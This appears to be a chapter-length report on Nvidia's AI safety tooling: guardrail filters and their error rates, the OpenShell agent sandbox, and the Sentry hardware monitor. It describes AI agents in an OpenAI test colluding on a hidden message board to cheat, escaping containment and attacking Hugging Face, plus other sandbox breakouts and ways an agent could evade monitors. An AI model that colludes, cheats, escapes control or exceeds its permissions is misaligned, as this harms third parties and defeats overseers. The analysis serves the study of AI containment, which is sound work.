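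The annotators labeled whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label did not show whether the problem was the question or the answer. A conversation could be labeled unsafe even if the chatbot had refused a dangerous request. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether the answers in unsafe conversations were safe. Without those votes, the filter's score for answers on one outside test fell from 75 to 51.

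These are F1 scores, a common measure for filters. Precision is the share of a filter's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful content that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained filter scored about 87 out of 100 for both questions and answers on Nvidia's own test. It averaged 81 across four outside measurements, compared with 76 for a similar filter from Meta and 83 for WildGuard. WildGuard had an advantage because two of the four measurements came from the same collection as its training data.

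Nvidia had already created a different dataset for topic control. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) used language models to write 1,080 conversations in nine fields and then inserted irrelevant questions. In a conversation about booking a flight, for example, the user asks how to get a pilot's license. The researchers kept the banking conversations out of the training data and used them for testing. In one version of the test, an Nvidia model deflected 23 percent of the irrelevant questions before training and 99 percent after. All the models did worse when people wrote the questions, so the 99 percent partly reflects how obvious the artificial questions were.

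Nvidia's research on jailbreaks relied on simpler methods. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) describes a detector that converts a message into numbers and has many small decision trees vote on whether it is a jailbreak attempt. Developers can retrain such a detector with little computing power as jailbreak attempts change. It outperformed most of the public detectors in the comparison, but the researchers noted that only real use could show how well it would work over time.

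### The safety recipe

In July 2025, Nvidia combined its filters with tools for testing and retraining models in what it called a safety recipe for AI agents. A company would test an openly available model for harmful answers and security weaknesses, then train it further on safety data, install it, and run it with NeMo Guardrails. *Safety for Agentic AI* specified eight Nvidia H100 or A100 GPUs for running the main model.

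Nvidia reported that the retraining raised one model's content safety score from 88 to 94 percent, halving its failure rate, without measurably reducing its accuracy on other tasks. However, part of the test used Nvidia's own dataset, with another Nvidia model as the judge, and some of the retraining data came from the same collection.

The security score rose from 56 to 63 percent. This is the share of tests on which the model did better than average, not the share of attacks it resisted. A model could score above 90 percent and still have serious weaknesses if most other models were also weak.

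By November 2026, Nvidia had marked the recipe as deprecated and told users to move to something else. The license lets companies keep and modify the code, and NeMo Guardrails is still in use. But companies that had built their safety process around the recipe would now have to maintain it themselves or find a replacement.

### Current models and independent tests

Nvidia's newer filters belong to its Nemotron family. The *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), released in June, handles images as well as text and supports 12 languages. With 4 billion parameters, it is small enough to check messages quickly. Its F1 scores on the WildGuard test were 85 for questions and 77 for answers.

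Its results varied much more on other tests. On MM-SafetyBench, it correctly classified only 55 percent of the harmful requests, which combine text and images. Some ask for legal or financial advice, which many people would not consider harmful, so the misses partly reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful.

Nvidia also ran the filter on three collections of questions, all of which it assumed were harmless. The filter wrongly flagged 3 percent of the questions about exam material, 6 percent of those about documents and 0.1 percent of those about diagrams. A company that processes documents could therefore have 60 times as many false alarms as one that explains diagrams with the same filter.

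*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently compared 18 filters, including an older Nvidia filter with 8 billion parameters. It tested them on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on answers from four language models. Nvidia's filter scored 86.0 on prompts and 80.8 on answers, while the averages were 75.8 and 70.5 and the best scores were 91.2 and 86.1. Nvidia's filter was considerably more likely to miss harmful content than to block harmless content.

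It was much worse at identifying the type of harm in a prompt, scoring 27 against the best filter's 62. Developers classify harm in different ways, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a company needs the correct category if it wants to block fraud but allow swearing, or to tell a customer why it blocked a request.

### Why filters make mistakes

A filter works from text, but whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. A bank customer who asks how check fraud works may be planning a crime or may have just received a suspicious check. Both kinds of customer can send the same message, and training can't teach a filter to tell them apart without more information.

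Filters can also mistakenly block harmless requests that contain alarming words. "How do I kill a recurring payment?" is an ordinary banking question, but a filter that gives too much weight to "kill" may block it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a newer type of filter on harmless requests of this kind and found that it still flagged 4 percent of them as unsafe.

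Small error rates matter because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a filter detects 98 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of ordinary ones. A company receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000,000 ordinary ones:

Harmful requests missed: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

Ordinary requests blocked: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

The filter blocks 10,980 customer requests, and only 980 of them, about 9 percent, are harmful.

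The same arithmetic explains why a good test score can be misleading. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests, this filter would have an F1 score of about 98. On the company's actual traffic, the same filter would score about 16. A company therefore needs to measure errors on its own customers' messages.

The operator can usually adjust how readily the filter blocks, but reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Adding a second filter has a similar effect. In the 2023 test of text-davinci-003, adding the output check raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 87 to 97 percent, but it also raised the share of helpful prompts blocked from 3 to 5 percent. Someone has to decide whether blocking ten more of every hundred harmful requests justifies refusing two more of every hundred helpful ones, and the answer should differ between a bank and a suicide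 prevention service.

### Who decides what to block

With Nvidia's toolkit, the company that runs the chatbot decides what it should be allowed to say. The company's developers list the active checks in a configuration file, as Nvidia's *Guardrails Configuration* explains, and can disable a check by removing it. They can also rewrite the questions that the moderation checks put to a language model. Rebedea and colleagues presented this control as an advantage, since organizations disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say.

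The newest filter makes such changes easier still. A company can write its own policy in ordinary English and tell the filter to ignore any others. In Nvidia's example, a user asks which supplements might lower cholesterol. The filter labels this unsafe under the default policy but safe under one that permits general health advice. A pharmacy has good reason to want that change, but a seller of dubious supplements can make it just as easily.

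Companies have commercial reasons to block some content even when no law requires it. Sreedhar and colleagues mention a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. But market pressure does more to reduce wrongful blocks than misses. Customers complain when a filter wrongly blocks them, so the company soon learns of the mistake. If a bank's filter lets through an explanation of check fraud, the victim may be another bank's customer, and the first bank may never find out.

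A regulator could correct for this by requiring certain checks and setting a maximum error rate. NeMo Guardrails would help with enforcement, because an inspector can read the rules in Colang. In Etikala's guide, the toolkit runs as a separate service and the agent's code stays the same, so a bank could put its compliance department, rather than the agent's developers, in charge of the rules. The inspector would still need people to review a sample of the messages that the filter allowed, because a log of blocked messages does not include the ones it missed.

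Even a perfect text filter would not make an AI agent safe, because the agent can delete the wrong file without writing anything objectionable. Nvidia's later product OpenShell instead limits what an agent can access.

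## OpenShell: limits on what an AI agent can reach

Nvidia released OpenShell on March 16, 2026, at GTC, its developer conference. OpenShell is a runtime that places each AI agent in a sandbox and checks the agent's access to files, networks and models against a written policy. Nvidia included it in NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people install on their own computers to organize files or do research online, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026). Quartz quoted Huang as saying at the launch, "Now it's enterprise ready."

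OpenClaw badly needed better security because it runs around the clock with access to its owner's files and passwords, and users extend it with add-ons written by strangers. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) cites more than 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's official marketplace and over 130 security flaws disclosed in 2026.

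### From filtering text to restricting actions

Text filters such as NeMo Guardrails are less useful for an agent that can write and run a program, because the program's effects may not appear in any text the filter checks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) quotes a statement in Nvidia's own security guidance that "application-level controls are insufficient" for such agents. Once an agent hands control to another program, the application monitoring the agent can no longer track what happens.

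In its launch post, Nvidia argued that existing tools could reliably provide only two of safety, capability and autonomy. An agent without the tools and data it needs is safe and autonomous, but it can't finish the job. One that asks permission at every step is safe and capable, but someone has to supervise it constantly. An agent with full access and no supervision is capable and autonomous, but its only restraints are inside the program they are supposed to restrain. Nvidia made the same objection to the built-in limits of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, although it called those limits valuable.

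OpenShell reduces the number of decisions people have to make, though it doesn't remove this trade-off. The operator (the person or company running the agent) approves a set of permissions in advance, then reviews only requests that fall outside it. This works best when the operator can predict what the agent will need, which is easier for a weekly report than for open-ended research.

### How OpenShell confines an agent

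OpenShell has four main parts, according to Nvidia (2026). A sandbox holds the agent, and a supervisor checks the requests that leave the sandbox. A gateway starts and stops sandboxes and sends them their policies. A policy prover checks the policies.

In the policy, the operator lists the folders the agent may read and those it may also change. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* (2026) specifies that all other folders are inaccessible. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux operating system, enforces the list on the agent and every program it starts, so the agent cannot get around the list by writing a new program.

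OpenShell also restricts the programs running inside the sandbox. They run without administrator rights, and Linux blocks system commands that they might use to spy on other programs or break out of the sandbox. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that operators cannot turn this filter off or give the agent administrator rights.

All network traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy, which blocks every connection unless the policy lists both the destination and the program making the connection. A policy can therefore let a code-management tool reach a code-hosting site while blocking every other program from that site. The proxy can also inspect individual web requests, so a policy can let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

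The last set of rules covers access to language models. The agent sends its requests to one internal address, and OpenShell passes them to a model the operator has chosen. OpenShell adds the password for that model's service itself, so the agent never has it. Nvidia's "privacy router" can keep sensitive material on a model on the operator's own machine and use outside models such as Claude or GPT only when the policy permits. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, adds that the router uses technology from Gretel, a company Nvidia acquired in 2025, to remove personal details from prompts before they leave. A rule that sends everything to a local model is exact, but a rule that sends only sensitive material there depends on software to recognize what is sensitive, and that software can go wrong in the same ways as a text filter.

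Operators can change the network and model rules while the agent is working. To change the file and process rules, they have to destroy the sandbox and create a new one.

Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes the permissions as "scoped to the declared task," but the policy format has no field for a task's purpose. Someone has to work out and list the folders, sites and programs the task requires, and the runtime enforces that list even if it doesn't suit the task.

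The policy prover helps with part of this work by using formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set. If they don't, it can identify a specific action that would cross the boundary. It cannot determine whether the boundary is sensible. Someone other than the operator could also set the boundary. For example, a regulator or insurer could set maximum permissions for all hospitals, and each hospital could use the prover to show that its own policies stay within them.

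### Why the rules do not depend on obedience

Instructions and training influence only what the model tries to do, while OpenShell's rules, like the runtime's limit in the earlier hospital example, apply whatever the model tries. When the agent attempts to open a connection, the proxy compares the destination with a list, so arguing for an exception has no effect. The agent cannot take another route because the sandbox has no other connection to the outside.

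OpenShell treats passwords for other services similarly. The agent works with a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real password only after a request has passed its checks. A malicious add-on that steals the placeholder cannot use it to log in from somewhere else.

Persuasion can still work where a person has to approve a request. When the proxy blocks a destination that is not on the list, OpenShell shows the request to the operator, who can approve it. The agent can also propose a change to its own policy. A manipulated agent may give the person reviewing these requests a convincing reason to approve a bad one, and a reviewer who has already approved many harmless requests that day may not look closely at the next.

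Nvidia claimed in its launch post that an agent could not override OpenShell's constraints "even if compromised." That is true only while the agent cannot reach the supervisor, the software that enforces those constraints. In Nvidia's June developer guide, a supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted program beneath it. By October, Nvidia had moved the supervisor out of the sandbox, so an agent that took over its sandbox would no longer share it with the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which adapts OpenShell for stronger isolation, makes the general point that such controls are only as strong as the separation between agent and supervisor.

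### A policy for one task

Suppose a company wants an agent to summarize its sales every Monday and post the summary on an internal web page. In plain words, the policy might be:

- The agent may read the weekly sales folder but not change it.
- The agent's program may post to the sales summary page on the company's internal server. The proxy must block any other request to that server.
- All requests for a language model go to a model on the company's own machine.

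The agent also gets the system files it needs to run and a working folder for drafts. OpenShell denies everything else. On Monday the agent attempts four actions:

| Attempted action | Result | What OpenShell's network log records |
|---|---|---|
| Read last week's sales file | Allowed | Nothing, because no connection is involved |
| Post the summary to the internal page | Allowed | The destination, the program and the reason for allowing it |
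| Open the payroll folder | Refused by Linux | Nothing, because no connection is involved |
| Upload the sales file to an outside file-sharing site | Refused by the proxy | The destination, the program and the reason for refusing it |

The contents of the log entries are as Nvidia describes them. The refused upload also appears on the operator's screen as a request for approval. The attempt to open the payroll folder is just as good a sign that something has gone wrong, but it may go unrecorded unless the company also turns on Linux's built-in auditing. Nvidia's security guide describes a startup message about the file rules in force, but that message does not show what the agent later tried to open.

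The second sentence of the network rule determines what happens if the agent tries to delete the summary page instead of posting to it. The proxy blocks the request because the company told it to enforce the rule. By default, the proxy only audits individual web requests, logging violations but letting the requests through. If the company had not turned on request inspection, the proxy would have checked only the server and the program and would not have detected the deletion.

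Nvidia recommends starting with auditing and switching to enforcement once the rules have proved correct, because enforcing a mistaken rule could stop legitimate work. This is sensible advice, but a company that never switches will record violations without blocking them.

The file rules have a similar default. If the computer's version of Linux does not support Landlock, OpenShell issues a serious warning and starts the agent without the file restrictions. Only ordinary file permissions would then protect the payroll folder. An operator can choose a stricter setting that stops the agent from starting without Landlock. "Denial by default" is therefore accurate for network destinations but less so for individual web requests, and it holds for files only on systems that support Landlock.

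### Harm within the rules

The agent in the example could post a summary with the wrong figures, or copy customers' names from the sales file onto a page that the whole company reads. OpenShell would allow both actions because each uses a permitted program to send a permitted request to a permitted page. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, tests of NemoClaw by the security firm Lasso point to the same general problem, that data can leave through channels the policy allows.

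SAP, a German company whose software runs finance and purchasing for many large businesses, adds its own controls for this reason. Boitano explains in *NVIDIA and SAP Bring Trust to Specialized Agents* that OpenShell determines whether an action can run safely, while SAP's software determines whether it should happen at all. For example, an agent might have permission to contact the payment system, but SAP's software could still stop it from paying an unapproved invoice. That check requires knowledge of the company's business, which a general-purpose runtime doesn't have.

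A policy can also be too broad. Nvidia warns that every permitted destination is a possible way for data to get out, and that a rule open to any program defeats the purpose of listing programs. But narrow rules interrupt the agent, and an employee who has to add a website to the list every hour may eventually allow far more than the task needs. The runtime will enforce that policy just the same.

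The operator can loosen the rules at any time, which is useful when the task changes. An approved destination stays open for as long as that sandbox exists, even after a restart. OpenShell therefore offers little protection against a careless or malicious operator.

### Tests and a serious flaw

The best outside evidence on NemoClaw comes from Niu and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia. They tested OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a simplified version of OpenClaw with extra defenses) against 406 simulated attacks, using five language models. They planted fake passwords in the agent's files and checked whether these leaked into places such as its replies, outgoing messages, stored memory or logs.

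Attacks succeeded between 20 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the software and model. NemoClaw changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. SeClaw cut the rate against GPT-5.4 from 70 to 22 percent, partly by removing features that attackers could use. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already about 22 percent on every platform, so SeClaw's defenses barely helped.

This is a poor result for NemoClaw as a complete product, but it is weaker evidence about OpenShell. Several of the places the researchers checked for leaks are inside OpenShell's boundary. An agent that copies a password into its own memory file or repeats it to the user has not necessarily opened a forbidden folder or contacted a forbidden site. A fair test of OpenShell would give an agent a narrow policy, let it try to reach something the policy forbids, and count how often it succeeds.

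No independent test of that kind appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which presents a competing sandbox, describes OpenShell's features as broader and better tested than that sandbox's, but leaves a systematic comparison to future work. Two days after the launch, Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, said OpenShell still needed outside security audits and working deployments in regulated industries to prove it was ready for large companies. He also warned that companies treating NemoClaw as sufficient governance would be "underprotected."

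In August, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in OpenShell that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) rates its severity at 9.9 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to apply the updates in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026). Serious flaws turn up in most widely used sandboxes, and this one does not discredit the idea of enforcing rules outside the agent. But Nvidia disclosed it five months after Huang called the software ready for business, and anyone relying on OpenShell alone would have had no other protection if an attacker escaped.

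### License, hardware and control of the project

Nvidia published OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software without paying. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agents run in it without modification. Ashley saw a commercial strategy in this, because if companies made OpenShell their standard, Nvidia would control the boundary around agents that run on its competitors' models.

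OpenShell does not require an Nvidia chip, and the developer guide gives instructions for ordinary Linux computers and Macs. Nvidia still has an interest in selling hardware for it, because the privacy router needs a model running locally, and a good local model needs a powerful machine. The launch post suggests an Nvidia desktop system or a computer with an Nvidia graphics card.

In the developer guide, Nvidia also provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for losses from using it. Such terms are normal for free software, but they are hard to reconcile with Huang's argument that liability makes new safety laws unnecessary, because they are meant to leave the operator responsible when the safeguard fails. A small company may have neither the expertise to check the sandbox nor the money to pay for the damage.

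On November 10, Nvidia gave the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software for data centers. Barkley (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organizations building OpenShell into their products would now govern it. Huang resigned two days later, and Kelly (2026) reported in *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* that the news drew attention away from the donation. The donation weakens Ashley's concern about Nvidia's control, and outsiders can inspect the code. But companies that sell agents will have a large influence over how strict the default settings are, and the donation gives regulators and the public no formal role.

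### Who uses it

SAP, one of the better-documented adopters, has made OpenShell the security layer for all agents on its Business AI Platform, including those that customers build, according to Boitano. SAP's engineers also contribute code, mainly to strengthen the runtime, model policies, connect it to companies' identity systems and improve audits. Boitano works for Nvidia, though, and does not report how many SAP customers run agents this way.

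Red Hat, which sells Linux and other open-source software to businesses, announced that it was integrating OpenShell with its AI platform, where customers can deploy it alongside models they host themselves. Red Hat had already added NeMo Guardrails to a related product, so its customers can combine that tool's text filters with OpenShell's limits on what an agent can reach.

On December 1, Nvidia announced that ten American organizations had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. Some of these adoptions seem to be still in progress. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), published the same day, says OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent. *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link*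 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October CrowdStrike had begun connecting its Falcon Guardian security product to OpenShell but had only planned a link to Sentry, Nvidia's hardware monitor.

Barkley gives much larger totals, saying that hundreds of organizations use OpenShell and that the project has received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. These are Nvidia's own figures, and an organization that had only tried the software on one laptop could count as a user. The totals also do not show how many organizations have switched their rules from logging violations to blocking them.

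## The Open Agent Safety Platform and its hardware monitor

OpenShell runs on the same server as the agents it confines, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the server could switch OpenShell off. On September 28, 2026, Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with Nvidia Sentry, a new monitor that runs on a separate processor. Nvidia was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments. It claimed the platform could have prevented the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

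### The incidents behind the launch

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test independently. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt (2026), who worked on METR and Redwood Research's investigation, the agents used the board to help each other cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the unreleased model drove most of it.

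The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the test. On-call staff advise that OpenAI does not need to stop the run. |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised one of its internal systems. It adds protections over two days. |
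| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

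The agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of servers. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents also reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. An attacker with that much access could have done far more harm, because developers around the world download models from the site. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

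Hugging Face discovered the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it. Three days later, OpenAI, which was running the agents, detected the activity that led it to the same conclusion. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot for us and for the world," ABC News reports.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government system and tried to access dozens of US government and university websites. On September 25, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated test space, and Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Australian one caused any known serious damage, according to Wheatley's *Nvidia debuts enhanced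 safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (2026).

In a technical post on launch day, Nvidia (2026) attributed the escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than to any single new ability. Nvidia uses the term "agent drift" for an agent's movement away from its operator's instructions. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists the causes Nvidia gives for drift, including vague prompts, software bugs, missing tools and very long tasks. The term covers both an agent that misreads a prompt and tidies the wrong folder and 700 agents that spend days breaking into another company. A modest sandbox would probably be enough to contain the first agent, but the 700 agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

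### How many agents attacked

The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that more than 17,000 agents had attacked Hugging Face "over days and weeks." That would be about 24 times as many as METR and Redwood Research found.

The larger number almost certainly counts actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events," and Fortune (2026) gives the total as 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. If 700 agents took part, the average is

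17,600 ÷ 700 ≈ 25 actions per agent

over five days. The two counts are therefore compatible, and "weeks" is wrong for the attack itself, although OpenAI traced related behavior by its agents back to May.

Hugging Face said most of the 17,600 actions failed. But an isolated test required no contact with Hugging Face, so a monitor on OpenAI's side could have treated even a failed attempt as a warning. The agents averaged about 25 actions each, which would have given the monitor many chances to detect the activity, though a few agents may have taken a large share of the actions.

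### Five design principles

Nvidia compares its platform to the web browser. In the 1990s a web page could run harmful code on a visitor's computer. Browser makers responded by isolating each page, so that people could visit a site without trusting whoever wrote it. Nvidia wants operators to treat agents the same way. It derives five principles for doing so:

1. The operator should be able to verify a policy before an agent starts, as OpenShell's policy prover allows.
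2. Enforcement should be out-of-band, which means that it happens somewhere the agent cannot reach or alter.
3. The operator should control the path between the agent and its model.
4. The more authority an agent has, the more of its reasoning the operator should be able to see.
5. AI laboratories, companies that use agents, and hardware suppliers should share responsibility for safety.

The browser is a good precedent for isolating code but a weaker one for deciding what that code may do. Browser makers set nearly the same limits for every page, and most users never change them. OpenShell's operators write a policy for each kind of agent, so the quality of protection depends on the operator.

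Linking authority to visible reasoning will be hard for many customers. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a monitor can check these for signs of trouble. But a company that rents a model can see only what the supplier shares, which may be a summary of those steps or nothing. The steps themselves may also leave out what led to the action.

Shared responsibility is a familiar idea from cloud computing, where the cloud company secures its buildings and machines and the customer secures its accounts and settings. It is a sensible way to divide the work, but it does not settle who pays for harm to an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

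### How Sentry works

Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, Nvidia's newest DPU, which has its own processor cores, memory and operating system. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, a group of racks sold as one system, the agent's software runs on a server's CPU, while the model runs on GPUs elsewhere in the system. The DPU is on the server's only path to the model.

An agent uses this path constantly. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example runs its billing agent on such a system. The agent's software sends the model an invoice and a description of the task, and the model replies with an instruction to look up the patient's account. The software does so, then sends back the result and requests the next step. Each request passes through the DPU, where Sentry can check which agent sent it and on whose authority, then compare the agent's activity with the hospital's policy. Sentry also combines the agent's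 messages, its use of tools and OpenShell's earlier decisions into a single record, so it can take into account that the agent has just tried to open a forbidden folder.

Sentry is built on DOCA, Nvidia's software for programming its DPUs. *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX* (Mitchell, 2026) describes DOCA functions that control access to files, observe agents and other programs, and isolate parts of a shared network. Mitchell was writing about a storage system, but the functions suggest what a monitor on a DPU can observe and block.

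According to Nvidia, Sentry can quarantine the agent within milliseconds if it breaks the rules or acts suspiciously. A model often takes a second or more to write a reply, so Sentry could cut the agent off from the model before the next reply arrives. The agent's software cannot plan without a model, but a program the agent has already started may not stop. Such a program might go on copying files, so a full quarantine also has to block its network connections.

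### What the separate processor adds

If the billing agent used a flaw in OpenShell like the one Nvidia disclosed in August to gain administrator control of the server, it could turn off the supervisor, rewrite the policy and delete the logs. If OpenShell were the only safeguard, nothing on that server would then stop the agent from sending patient records to a stranger. With Sentry in place, the records would still have to pass through the DPU, and administrator control of the server does not include control of the DPU. Sentry could block the transfer, and its record of what happened would survive. Hospital managers and outside investigators could trust that record more than logs the agent could have edited.

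The extra processor does not improve the policy. If the hospital's technicians mistakenly permitted the agent to contact a file-sharing site, both OpenShell and Sentry might allow the connection. One can keep working after the other has failed, but the same people usually configure both. Sentry's ability to act on suspicious behavior can help because an agent might behave suspiciously while using a permitted connection. But its detection will sometimes be wrong, and a hospital that loses a day's billing to a false alarm may set Sentry to send warnings and leave the agent running.

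A DPU may also miss some activity. If the agent's software encrypts its requests all the way to the model, the DPU can detect only their destination and size, unless the operator gives it the means to read them. An agent that deletes files on the server's own disk may create no network traffic. An agent that controlled the server might run a small model there and no longer need the path that Sentry guards, though small models are much less capable.

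### Could the platform have prevented the breach?

Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters at a briefing before the launch that the platform "could have stopped the breach," according to The Straits Times. He was judging by what Nvidia knew of the breach, and said laboratories would have had to be using the technology early on to evaluate their models.

OpenAI could not have met this condition in full. Nvidia introduced Sentry on September 28, more than two months after the attack. In January Nvidia had said the BlueField-4 would be available in the second half of 2026, which began one week before the agents reached the internet. OpenShell had been available since March, but Nvidia's June developer guide still placed the supervisor inside each agent's sandbox. The version OpenAI could have installed in July may also have contained the serious flaw that Nvidia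 disclosed in August, and the agents were being tested on their ability to find and exploit such flaws.

Boitano's claim is more reasonable if it means that the finished platform would stop a similar attack today. For the platform to do so, OpenAI's engineers would have to install OpenShell and Sentry on every server that ran the test. Whoever designed the test would have to write a policy that allowed only what the test required, and the engineers would have to set OpenShell to block violations, because by default it logs some without blocking them. Security staff would have to let Sentry quarantine agents automatically or be ready to respond to its warnings at any hour.

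The policy for this test would be harder to write than usual because OpenAI wanted the agents to attack the practice targets. Sentry would have to allow those attacks and quarantine agents that attacked anything else, which is feasible if the policy lists the permitted targets. But OpenAI already had controls meant to keep its agents off the internet, and the agents got past them. A second set of controls would have made it harder for them to reach the internet, but they could still have done so if those controls had flaws, including ones no one has found yet.

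OpenAI had also deliberately turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and the filters would have spoiled the test by making them refuse to attack. OpenAI could still have used Nvidia's OpenShell, because isolating a test does not make a model refuse.

The launch reports describe no experiment to support the claim. Nvidia could have tested the platform against agents of similar ability, or replayed the attack log to show at which action Sentry would have intervened. It may soon be well placed to do the replay, because it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, which holds the log, for about $13 billion. The purchase gives Nvidia another reason to want people to believe that the problem has a solution.

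OpenAI similarly concludes in its report that its own guardrails for customers would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had a tool that could have detected the incident but was not using it in the test.

The June 27 alert is a more serious problem for Nvidia's claim. OpenAI's monitoring worked that day, and staff traced the activity to agents in the cybersecurity test but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An automatic quarantine would have stopped the agents without waiting for staff, but staff who saw no reason to stop the run might then have released the agents or relaxed the rule that caught them.

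Huang repeated his engineering argument to CNBC on the day of the launch, adding that "if it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable," The Straits Times reports. But the decision in June was a failure of judgment and organization, and companies can also fix such failures, with clearer rules about who must stop a test and when. OpenAI's plan includes a more centralized incident response process as well as better containment and monitoring.

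The platform would probably have made the breach less likely if OpenAI had installed and configured it well. OpenAI took a similar view of the general approach, since one lesson in its report is that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. Nvidia has not shown that its product would have been enough to prevent the breach.

### Who joined and who did not

More than 100 organizations were working with the platform at launch, according to Nvidia. They included Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Cisco, SAP and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Their involvement varied. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had connected its Claude agents to the platform and that SpaceX's AI business was applying it to its Grok models. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Salesforce linked OpenShell to Slack, its workplace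 messaging service, so that employees can review what an agent has done and approve or reject its requests for more access.

These arrangements mainly help customers who use finished agents. The Hugging Face attack came from a laboratory's internal test, and a laboratory can connect its products to OpenShell without running its own tests inside it. Boitano would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with the platform and referred the question to the companies.

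OpenAI, Meta and Google were not on the launch list, although all three had disclosed incidents. Their absence does not show that they rejected the platform. Google has its own chips and can build its own controls around them. OpenAI's absence is more surprising because it works mostly on Nvidia chips, but it had published its own plan for containment and monitoring a month earlier. None of the three was among the ten OpenShell adopters that Nvidia named on December 1.

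### How much Nvidia hardware it takes

OpenShell runs on Intel and Arm processors, though Nvidia has optimized it for its own Vera CPU. Sentry is an optional addition that needs a BlueField DPU. The Straits Times describes both as open-source tools, but free software is of limited use to a customer without the processor it runs on. The protection a customer gets depends on the equipment:

| Equipment | OpenShell's limits | Separate monitor | Monitor on the only path to the model |
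|---|---|---|---|
| Server with an Intel or Arm CPU and no BlueField-4 | Yes | No | No |
| Server with a BlueField-4 | Yes | Yes, with Sentry | Only if the operator routes all model traffic through it |
| Vera Rubin POD | Yes | Yes, with Sentry | Yes |

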